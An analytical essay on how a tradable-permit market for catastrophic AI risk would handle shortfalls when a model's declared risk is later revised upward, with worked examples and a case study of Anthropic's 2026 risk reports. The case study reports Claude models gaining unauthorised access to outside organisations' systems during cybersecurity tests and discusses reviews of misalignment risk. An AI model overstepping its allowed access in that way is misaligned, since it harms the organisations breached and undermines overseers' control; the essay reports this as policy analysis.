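# Who surrenders extra permits when a deployed AI model proves riskier than declared

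## How a permit market for catastrophic risk would work, and where a shortfall comes from

A permit market, often called cap-and-trade, caps the total amount of a harmful activity and lets firms buy and sell permits for shares of that total. The best-known example is the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which opened in 2005 and covers greenhouse gases from power plants, heavy industry, flights and shipping. Several writers have suggested using the same design for advanced AI. In one version, the cap applies to the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe, and developers must hold permits for the risk their models impose on everyone else. The market would have to rely on estimates of that risk, which can change. Suppose a developer holds enough permits for the risk it declared and deploys its model, but new evidence then shows that the model was more dangerous than anyone thought.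 Unless someone supplies the missing permits, the market has failed to enforce its cap.

The terms come from carbon markets. A cap is the total number of permits that a regulator issues for a period. In the EU system, according to the European Commission, one permit gives the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and the cap shrinks every year. Firms monitor and report their emissions and then surrender permits, meaning they hand them to the regulator to cancel. The permits surrendered each year cover the previous year's emissions, according to EUR-Lex's *EU emissions trading system*, a summary of the law. A firm that surrenders too few pays a heavy fine. The compliance period is the time over which a firm must balance its account. California's compliance periods last several years, and its cap falls over time. *USA*, the International Carbon Action Partnership's profile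 of the state's programme, lists a cap of 394.5 million tonnes in 2015 and 334.2 million in 2020.

Trading saves money without changing the total emissions the regulator allows. If one firm can cut a tonne of emissions more cheaply than another, it cuts more than it has to and sells its spare permits to the other firm.

A permit for catastrophic risk would cover an amount of probability instead of a tonne of emissions. For example, one permit could give a developer the right to impose an estimated one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. A developer whose models carry an estimated 0.03% chance per year of causing a catastrophe would then need 300 permits. An outside evaluator would check the estimate, which would then become the developer's declared risk and determine how many permits it first surrenders.

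The economic case for a shared limit is that each developer bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this with three laboratories racing for one commercial prize, where each laboratory's speed adds to the hazard. In Gan's illustrative calibration, if one laboratory nearly stops its capability research, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three were bound by the same restraint, because the two rivals slow down only partly. Gan's common rule limits the share of computing power that goes into research, so the result supports a binding limit of some kind but is little evidence for or against permits in particular.

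### The nearest proposals

No market in catastrophe permits exists. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It provides for internal controls and outside audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The role of evaluator is also mostly unfilled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision about how much risk to accept.

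The closest thing to a detailed permit scheme for dangerous AI is Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a short article that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. It proposes that a regulator identify high-stakes training runs by their computing power and related signs of capability, then cap the total computing power available for those runs in a given period. Developers would hold tradable permits denominated in units of compute. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer, which would lower the number of permits it needs per unit of compute if its safeguards are strong and raise the number if they are weak. Random audits and escalating penalties would deter cheating.

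Christoph chose compute because data centres already meter, log and bill it. The cap therefore limits compute rather than the harm people are worried about, as Christoph concedes: "Compute is not harm." A developer could also split a large run into pieces to stay under the threshold. The multiplier adjusts the permit requirement for risk, but it may need revising after a run has finished. A run of 100 compute units at a multiplier of 1 needs 100 permits. If an evaluation months after the run shows that the multiplier should have been 1.5, the run needed 150. Christoph does not say who would supply the other 50.

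Other permit proposals cover only inputs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a scenario in which countries cap their production of robots and compute and auction tradable permits to build them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes allowances for the computation that deployed models use, to save energy and help smaller firms compete. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) examines market mechanisms for AI and selects insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence, but not permits.

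The idea of rationing risk comes from a different literature. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a risk tolerance, the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems. They would like regulators to set it, as the US aviation authority does for catastrophic aircraft failures, and to express it as a probability times a severity per unit of time. They describe the tolerance as a budget that developers may "spend". For instance, a developer that wants better coding ability might put more of its budget towards the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. To make the budget usable, they pair a capability threshold with a required safeguard. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark must have a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge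 in a footnote that such quantitative links between capability and risk, which a permit market would depend on, are still hard to establish.

In that framework, a developer moves its budget between its own capabilities. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, does something similar with datasets, hardware and models. It continually re-estimates how much of the budget each has used and lets unused budget in one offset an excess in another. A permit market would extend this offsetting across companies, so a company that exceeded its budget would have to pay one with budget to spare.

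*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closest to a cap measured in probability. It suggests that the US government could require each company to stay below a set existential risk, such as 1% per month, as judged by a weighted average of third-party assessors' estimates. The assessors would have employee-level access, and companies could not trade the permission. The group thinks a well-run version would be the ideal regime, but warns that it might go wrong because companies would pressure the assessors and nobody could prove that a given judgement was biased. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a regulator that wants to guarantee both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a limit on delay needs to know the least that safety research can be relied on to deliver.

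*Risk Contracts*, a forum post from about 2016, is the one proposal that makes probabilities tradable. It would create budgets for the chance of destroying the world, modelled on carbon permits. Under its liability rule, anyone who transfers part of a budget must first deduct the probability that the recipient will break the terms, so the buyer's possible misconduct reduces the seller's budget in advance. When an estimate is revised, by contrast, the error is in the seller's figure for its own risk and emerges after the sale.

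### Developers A, B and C

This example uses a cap of 1,000 units, which is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year from all deployed models together. The figure is invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The cap is far stricter than the AI Futures Project's example, where 1% a month for each of three companies adds up to about 360,000 units a year.

The regulator gives Developer A 400 permits and Developers B and C 300 each. The evaluator estimates the risk from A's models at 250 units, so A sells its 150 spare permits to B, which declares 450 units. C declares 300 and does not trade. Each developer surrenders permits equal to its declared risk, the regulator cancels all 1,000, and the cap appears to have held. Then new evidence arrives, as it has for real AI risk assessments, and the evaluator raises its estimate of A's risk to 400 units.

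| Developer | Permits received | Declared risk | Bought or sold | Surrendered | Revised risk | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 250 | −150 | 250 | 400 | 150 |
| B | 300 | 450 | +150 | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 150 |

The shortfall is the number of permits the revised risk requires minus the number already surrendered, here 400 − 250 = 150. Surrendering permits later to cover the shortfall is called a true-up.

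If A had declared 400 from the start, it would have needed all its permits and sold none. B, with 300 permits for 450 units of risk, would have had to make its models safer, hold some of them back or buy permits from C. A's wrong declaration therefore allowed 150 extra units of risk from B's models, although B declared its own risk correctly. Here the shortfall equals the number of permits A sold, but it need not. If the evaluator had revised A's risk to 500, A would be 250 permits short, 100 more than it sold. A developer that sold no permits can also be short.

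Adding the three risks together slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the three are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0004)(1 − 0.00045)(1 − 0.0003), or about 1,149.6 units rather than 1,150. One commenter on *Risk Contracts* made the same objection to its budgets, which subtract probabilities where they should multiply. The author replied that the effect is negligible for small probabilities, which is true at this scale. The difference matters at the AI Futures Project's level, where three companies at 1% a month come to 36% a year by addition and about 30% by the correct calculation. A regulator working in that range could define the permit as a unit of hazard, the rate at which catastrophe threatens at each moment. Hazards add up exactly, and in Gan's notation, a cumulative hazard H converts to a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

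A more serious difference from carbon is that nobody can directly measure catastrophic risk afterwards. The EU lacked reliable emissions data in 2005 and based its first carbon caps on estimates, according to the European Commission. The permits issued exceeded actual emissions, and their price fell to zero in 2007. By the second phase, the EU had verified annual emissions figures and could use them to set the cap. A regulator of catastrophic risk would have no equivalent figures. A year without a catastrophe is 99.975% likely if A's true risk is 250 units and 99.96% likely if it is 400, so a quiet year is almost no help in determining which number was right. Any revision has to come from other evidence about the model.

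A owes the extra permits even if the year passed without a catastrophe, because a permit covers exposing other people to the risk, whatever the outcome. Another objection under *Risk Contracts* was roughly that someone who drives to the cinema on Friday and gets home safely has lost nothing by Saturday and has a full life to risk again. A tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the air, while a danger that has passed leaves nothing behind. But if survival cancelled the obligation, no true-up would ever fall due, because a regulator can collect only if the catastrophe has not happened. The objection does have some force against the idea that a true-up repairs anything. Extra permits surrendered next year cannot make last year safer. They can only leave less room for risk in the future and give developers a reason to declare carefully.

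### Allowances, credits and what a buyer has bought

Everything A sold to B was an allowance, a permit that the regulator issued under the cap. Many markets also have credits, extra permits that somebody earns by proving a reduction. Under the California Code of Regulations, the California Air Resources Board, which runs the state's programme, creates allowances on a fixed schedule and gives each a serial number that shows which year's budget it came from. It issues offset credits under separate rules and limits how many a firm may use. Either kind covers up to one tonne. The Board requires the reduction behind a credit to be real, verifiable and additional, which roughly means that it would not have happened anyway.

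An allowance has no such claim behind it. A's 150 allowances were valid when A received them, when B bought them and when B surrendered them. The fault lies in A's declaration about its models, which B could not have discovered by examining the allowances. To protect itself, B would have had to investigate the safety of a competitor's model, which the competitor would be unlikely to allow. There is also no sensible way to pick out the bad allowances, since the 150 that A sold were identical to the 250 that it surrendered.

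In a version of this example with credits, A correctly declares 400 units and surrenders all 400 of its allowances. It also pays for a safety measure outside the capped industry, such as better screening of orders at firms that make synthetic DNA, and the regulator awards it 150 credits for a supposed reduction of 150 units. (The measure has to lie outside the cap because making A's own models safer would already lower its declared risk, and credits would count the same improvement twice.) B buys the credits and covers its 450 units with 300 allowances and 150 credits. The screening later turns out to have achieved nothing.

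The three developers' total risk is again 1,150 against a cap of 1,000, leaving them 150 permits short. This time, though, the credits B bought are defective. Each credit traces back to one project, which B could have investigated, or paid someone to investigate, before buying. The regulator also has the simple remedy of invalidation, which means deciding that a credit already issued does not count. California's rules allow this.

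A worthless credit does more harm if credits are added on top of the cap, as they usually are. But IETA (2025), the emissions-trading industry's association, notes that California will remove one allowance from a later budget for every offset that firms use against emissions from 2026 onwards. Under such a rule, the regulator has already removed an allowance to make up for a bad credit by the time anyone discovers the problem.

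Making the buyer liable means different things for credits and allowances. With credits, whoever holds or has used a defective permit must replace it, much as the owner of a forged banknote bears the loss. With allowances, the regulator would take valid permits from B because A misjudged its own model. The best argument for doing that is that B deployed 150 units of risk that the market would have had no room for if A had declared its risk accurately. B also paid for those units, probably at a price that A's mistake had pushed down.

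The 150 permits could come from three sources. Under seller liability, A must supply them because it made the faulty declaration and sold the permits. Under buyer liability, B must supply them. The third source is a reserve, a pool of permits that the regulator set aside in advance for this purpose, which carbon markets also call a buffer account. A regulator could combine these in an order of recourse, for example by going to A first, then the reserve, and to B only if both fail. If it collects from none of them, the effective cap is 1,150 permits, and the public bears the extra risk.

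## What evidence should trigger a true-up

A regulator has to decide that somebody owes 150 permits before it can collect them from A, from B or from a reserve. In the example, the evaluator raised its estimate of A's risk from 250 units to 400. The regulator needs to know why, because the reason determines whether A could have avoided the shortfall and when the extra risk began.

### Three reasons for a higher estimate

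A's declaration may have been wrong when A made it. A might have hidden a bad test result, or it might have made an honest mistake, such as believing that a safeguard covered all its users when it covered only most of them. In both cases the facts that put the risk at 400 already existed, and A either knew them or could have found them. A should therefore owe the extra permits from the first day of the declaration. Concealment deserves an added penalty, but A owes the same number of permits either way, because the public bore the same risk.

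Conditions can also change after an accurate declaration. Someone may find a way around a safeguard that used to work, A may connect the model to new tools, or ten times as many people may start using it. If this happens on 1 July, A should owe extra permits only for the second half of the year. Similarly, a power station that burns more coal from July owes more carbon permits, but that doesn't make its earlier reports false. When A makes the change itself, the regulator can demand the permits beforehand. If a safeguard fails without warning, A should owe extra permits from the day it fails rather than the day A notices, because otherwise A would save permits by noticing late.

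Sometimes the science changes while the model and its surroundings stay the same. A better test reveals an ability that older tests missed, or researchers identify a route to catastrophe that nobody had considered. In these cases, the risk was 400 all along. There is a case for charging A from the start, because the public was exposed to that risk and A earned money from the deployment. A developer that expected such bills might also keep spare permits.

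I think the case against backdating is stronger on practical grounds alone. A could not have declared 400 on evidence that nobody had, so a backdated bill cannot make its declaration more careful.

New science also usually affects more than one developer. If a better test raised every estimate by 60%, A, B and C would together need 1,600 permits for a year in which the regulator issued 1,000, and nobody would have any to sell. Requiring permits retroactively would also discourage developers from funding the research that finds such problems. The regulator should announce the new method, recalculate everyone's risk and apply the result from a fixed later date. California similarly does not invalidate old offset credits when it changes a measurement protocol. The past excess would then have no permits against it unless a reserve covered it.

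To tell whether a declaration was wrong when it was made or only in light of new science, the regulator can ask what risk a competent evaluator would have estimated on the declaration date, using the methods of the time and everything in the developer's records, including records the developer never read.

### Anthropic's two risk reports

A revision to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how easily these reasons mix. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first edition in February and the second in August. Each edition uses words to rate the catastrophic risk from all of the company's models together, including those it uses only internally.

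| Threat | February rating | August rating | Main reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Tests no longer register gains in ability |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low | Filters missing from contractor traffic |
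| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low | No increase |

The misalignment rating had been stable until then. A pilot report for Anthropic by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had also called the risk very low but not fully negligible. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic attributed the increase to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Senior staff had argued on both sides.

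In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that one incident from April went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model the February report had focused on. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

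Anthropic therefore had evidence from a January incident in its records when it issued the February rating, but did not know it had this evidence. If the January incident implied a higher risk, a permit regulator should treat the February declaration as wrong when made. The April incident came too late to inform that declaration, but it could still help show that the declared risk was too low, provided the model and its safeguards had not changed in between.

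The biological case is clearer. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and retroactively changed the February rating to "low".

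The filters had never covered that traffic, so February's declaration was wrong from its first day. The debt would run from then until Anthropic closed the gap in April. Any declaration for the second half of 2025 would need correcting too.

That debt might be only a few permits, even for a gap this long. Anthropic searched the contractors' messages for harmful biological content, and its staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. An evaluator should take this search into account, because looking for the early steps towards a catastrophe is much more informative than observing a year without one. Anthropic was more worried that the discovery meant other unknown gaps were more likely.

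Automated research is a concern because AI could speed up technical progress, including progress in AI itself, faster than anyone can control. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. A test that no longer captures improvements is a reason to ask for more permits in the next period, until somebody builds a better one, but it is not evidence that last year's risk was higher.

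It is also unclear whether this rating rose. The February summary gives it as "very low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the second edition, describes it as staying at "low". This may be because the February text changed in the meantime. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in May and expected Anthropic to update the public version. A permit registry would have to keep a dated copy of every declaration so that each revision could be compared with the version it replaced.

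METR has since reviewed parts of the August edition. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation, although Anthropic believed they had not.

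### From "very low" to a number of permits

None of these ratings can be converted directly into a number of permits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so a move from one rating to the next could correspond to ten permits or a thousand.

Greater uncertainty alone can trigger a true-up, because a permit covers estimated probability, and the estimate should average over the risk levels the evaluator thinks possible. Suppose the evaluator gives a 90% chance that A's true risk is 200 units and a 10% chance that it is 700. The average is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 700 = 250, which is what A declared. After some worrying incidents, the evaluator raises the chance of 700 to 40%. The average becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 700 = 400, so A owes 150 more permits even though the evaluator's best guess is still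 200. METR's position on misalignment is similar, in that it considers the risk probably low but accepts that the methods might miss a higher one.

The August report does give some numbers for novel weapons, which Mowshowitz sets out. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases it at 5–20% per decade. Its overall estimate ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches those figures if there are about ten such groups. That equals 5 to 2,000 permit units a year, so a single "low" can span a factor of 400. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low.

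These are also estimates for the whole world, but a permit account requires an estimate of one developer's share. Anthropic's reports distinguish the marginal risk, which its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, from the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk would make a poor basis for permits. If developers A and B each offer a model that could help the same attacker equally well, withdrawing either one changes little, so each could claim a marginal risk near zero and neither would surrender any permits. If B then withdrew its model, A's marginal risk would jump even though A had changed nothing. The regulator would do better to estimate the joint risk and divide it among the developers by a fixed rule, such as each model's share of use.

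Sabotage needs a further step, because most of its harm comes through other threats. In February, Anthropic concentrated on sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half or more. If an AI model had a 1% chance per year of committing such sabotage, and this would raise the chance of a later catastrophe from 2% to 3%, the added probability would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 units. The evaluator needs an estimate of the later catastrophe to calculate this figure, and any change to that estimate would change the figure too.

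Forecasts can supply the missing numbers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models reached several stated abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The permits needed for all models and all other causes together would then rise from 3,000 units to 15,000.

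*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar multiple by a different method, a simple model that combines historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or from 1,500 units to 10,000. The extra 12,000 expected deaths a year imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the two studies measure slightly different events, and a permit law would have to specify which one it covers.

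Both studies tie a higher risk to a test result that somebody can check. Before deployment, a regulator could adopt a schedule that states how much each result would change the risk estimate. The schedule should not depend on when experts expect a result. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants thought AI would not beat people at the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so. If A could have run a test before release and did not, the declaration was wrong from the start, and A should owe the extra permits from release. If nobody had yet devised the test, A should owe more only in future.

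### Rules that already require an update

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal trigger. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a model report. The report has to explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

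The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's reasoning. The Code's examples, which cover all three reasons for a revision, include further training or new tools, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and better evaluation methods. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. It must also generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

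A permit regulator could borrow most of this list. The Code doesn't need to distinguish a wrong declaration from new science, because the signatory only has to write the update. If an update can also require surrendering 150 permits, the regulator has to identify its cause and starting date.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The Act does not expressly require developers to re-estimate the risk of an unmodified model when testing improves.

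Anthropic issues its own reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework. The company can therefore change the standard between measurements, and it issued three new versions of the policy between late April and early July 2026. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but in a permit market such a change could erase a debt. The evaluator should calculate at least one period under both definitions to show how much of any change in the results comes from the wording.

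### Who should decide, and how the developer can reply

A should have to report evidence against its own declaration, but it should not decide how much weight that evidence gets. An outside evaluator is better placed to do that, if it has enough access. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on its terms. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

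Anthropic has since offered more. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and could not veto the publication of their analysis. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions.

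That may be tolerable for a published opinion but not for a permit debt. B and C could not check a decision that might take away their permits, and A could influence which evidence counted. The regulator needs the full evidence, even if the public sees a redacted version, and the power to order a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August edition.

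A workable procedure would let anyone submit evidence and require the developer to do so. A different evaluator from the one that checked the original declaration would then produce a new estimate, so that no evaluator judges its own mistake. The new evaluator would also identify what caused the discrepancy and when it began. The regulator would decide, and a separate panel would hear appeals.

A should see the draft decision and the evidence behind it, and have perhaps 30 days to answer. It should be able to contest the cause and the date as well as the number of units, because attributing the same 150 units to new science instead of a wrong declaration would cancel the whole backdated debt. The regulator should have to prove concealment. A should have to prove that a safeguard was working on a given date, because A holds the records. If B might have to replace permits, it needs a hearing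 too.

A would also know about the likely revision before other traders did. During those 30 days it could sell permits it was about to owe, or buy permits cheaply from developers that had not heard the news. The regulator should therefore suspend A's trading when it sends A the draft. If the new evidence suggests immediate danger, the regulator should be able to restrict the model at once and settle the permits afterwards.

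## How many extra permits are owed

The number of permits A owes depends on how much of the year the higher estimate applies to:

shortfall = (revised risk − declared risk) × fraction of the year affected

If A's declaration was wrong from 1 January, the fraction is 1 and A owes the full 150 permits. If the declaration was accurate until a safeguard failed on 1 July, the fraction is one half and A owes 75. When the risk changes more than once, the evaluator calculates the permits owed for each period and adds them up. If there is a second true-up for the same year, the regulator subtracts the permits A surrendered in the first.

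The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does a similar calculation for reactors, described in its *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021). When poor performance by an operator leaves a reactor in a degraded condition, for example with safety equipment out of action, NRC staff estimate how much this raised the annual frequency of core damage, even if no accident occurred. They average the degraded and normal frequencies, weighted by how long each condition lasted, and subtract the normal one. With A's numbers, the average is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 250 = 325, and 325 − 250 = 75. The NRC uses the result to help decide how closely to inspect the plant afterwards, but the operator doesn't have to buy permits.

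When two unrelated failings overlap, NRC staff assess each as though the other did not exist and then add the results, a convention that would undercount the permits owed. Suppose A has two safeguards that each halve the risk, and both fail on the same day. Either failure alone would raise the risk from 250 units to 500, so adding the two results gives an increase of 500. With both safeguards gone, the risk is 1,000 units, an increase of 750. The evaluator should therefore re-estimate A's total risk for each period of the year instead of assessing faults separately.

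The start date may be harder to establish than the size of the increase. Say A last confirmed on 1 May that a safeguard worked, then found it broken on 1 September and repaired it that day. Counting from 1 May, A owes about 50 permits. If the safeguard was equally likely to fail on any day in between, A owes about 25 on average. Counting from the last successful test thus overstates the debt on average, but A can reduce the excess by testing more often. With weekly tests, the excess falls to between one and two permits.

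### Charging for risk that has already passed

Surrendering a permit late can make up for an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, because the gas is still in the air, but not for a danger that has passed. *Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2025) models pollution as a stock, with a fraction δ carrying over from each period to the next, and sets δ at 1 for carbon. δ is usually 0 for catastrophic risk.

Sometimes the risk continues after a repair. If A's broken filter let somebody learn how to make a pathogen, that person still knows how after A repairs the filter. The evaluator should count that remaining danger in A's risk for later years, and A should surrender permits for it then. Risk that has ended raises a harder question.

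Suppose the evaluator discovers on 1 November that A's risk has been 400 units since January. Of the 150 extra permits, 125 cover the past ten months and 25 cover the remaining two. The regulator could require all 150 or only the 25.

There is a good economic reason to forgive the 125. If 1,000 units of risk a year best balances AI's benefits against its dangers, it will still do so next year. Cancelling 125 of next year's permits would limit that year's risk to 875 units and make developers give up uses whose benefits outweigh their dangers.

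Deterrence is a reason to count past exposure too. If A owed permits only for the remaining exposure, it would owe fewer each day the error went unnoticed, and almost none if the error was discovered on New Year's Eve. Counting past exposure removes that advantage. A still has the same reason to act quickly after the discovery, since it owes the 125 permits for past exposure whatever it does next but can avoid the other 25 by withdrawing the model.

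But deterrence only works on people who can learn of the risk before they act. Kaplow and Shavell (1996) concluded in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* that when courts measure harm more accurately, people take more suitable precautions and have more reason to learn about risks before they act. Greater accuracy has no such effect to the extent that people lack knowledge of the harm when they choose their precautions. This supports charging A for the past only when A could have found the error.

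Kaplow and Shavell also found that the parties to a case often spend more on proving the amount of harm than the extra accuracy is worth to society. If a permit costs $1 million, A would save $5 million by arguing the estimate down from 400 to 395, and could spend nearly that much on experts. The NRC lets staff stop refining an analysis and decide based on the best information available, because extra reviews have often taken more effort than the findings justified. A permit regulator could also ignore small discrepancies, as California's carbon market does with its 5% tolerance for under-reported emissions.

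Fairness to other developers is another reason to charge for past risk. C declared its risk correctly and surrendered permits for all of it, while A ran 125 units of risk over ten months without surrendering permits for them. At $1 million a permit, this gave A a $125 million advantage over C, which may have spent heavily to get its estimate right. The argument is weaker if A was as careful as C and was unlucky in what researchers later discovered.

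However, neither deterrence nor fairness requires the regulator to cancel permits. A payment of $125 million would hurt A just as much and remove the same advantage, while leaving next year's cap at 1,000. The regulator has reason to insist on permits for past risk only if the budget spans several years.

Suppose the law allows 10,000 units of risk over a decade, roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe, and developers overrun by 150 in the first year. Keeping to the budget leaves 8,850 units for the next nine years. People who have survived the first year might reasonably object that allowing the planned 9,000 would be no more dangerous to them than if A had never made its mistake. But a government that forgives an overrun of 150 every year will have allowed 11,500 units by the end of the decade. If it promised the public a limit on the total, it has broken that promise even if no catastrophe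 occurred.

If A could have declared the risk correctly, the sensible rule is to charge it for the whole year. Under a purely annual cap, A could pay cash for past exposure and surrender permits for the remaining exposure, but under a multi-year budget it should surrender permits for both. Overruns might also cancel out without repayment if overestimates are as frequent and as large as underestimates.

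### Why revisions should average zero

A good estimate already allows for what the evaluator might learn. Suppose that when A declares 250 units, the evaluator knows a new test is coming. With probability 1/4 the test will raise the estimate to 400, and with probability 3/4 it will lower it to 200. The average is 1/4 × 400 + 3/4 × 200 = 250, which is what A declared, so the expected revision is zero. If the expected revision were above zero, the evaluator would already have reason to think 250 was too low and should have raised the estimate.

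Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops tests from this property for whether people change their minds rationally. The tests require knowing how beliefs moved, but not what the right belief was.

The average change is zero even though A's estimate will probably fall, because the less likely rise is three times as large. The essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives an example of the reverse. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passenger's risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, a sign will appear if there is no waterfall. The passenger will probably see no sign and raise the estimate to 10%, but might see one and lower it to zero.

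As Carlsmith points out, no one should assign more than a 1/x chance to an estimate growing x-fold. For A, that means at most a 62.5% chance of ever reaching 400 units and a 10% chance of reaching 2,500. A regulator could check a declaration before accepting it by asking the evaluator to list the plausible revised estimates with their probabilities. If their probability-weighted average doesn't equal the declared figure, the declaration is already wrong.

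Carlsmith's own forecast failed a check of this kind. An earlier report by Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived. Carlsmith soon realised that anyone actually facing such systems should be much more worried than that, so the 5% was too low.

### What happens without refunds

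Under a true-up that works in both directions, A surrenders 150 more permits if its estimate rises to 400 and gets 50 back if it falls to 200. These adjustments average to zero. If the regulator requires more permits for rises but returns none for falls, A surrenders an average of 1/4 × 150 = 37.5 extra permits. Its total then averages 287.5 permits for a risk that averages 250.

The extra 37.5 permits pay twice for the same possibility. A's original 250 already included 100 permits for the one-in-four chance that its true risk was 400. This surcharge grows with the uncertainty, even among developers that declare the same risk:

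| Possible revised risk | Declared risk | Average extra permits without refunds | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 or 260, equally likely | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| 200 (probability 3/4) or 400 (1/4) | 250 | 37.5 | 15% |
| 150 (probability 9/10) or 1,150 (1/10) | 250 | 90 | 36% |

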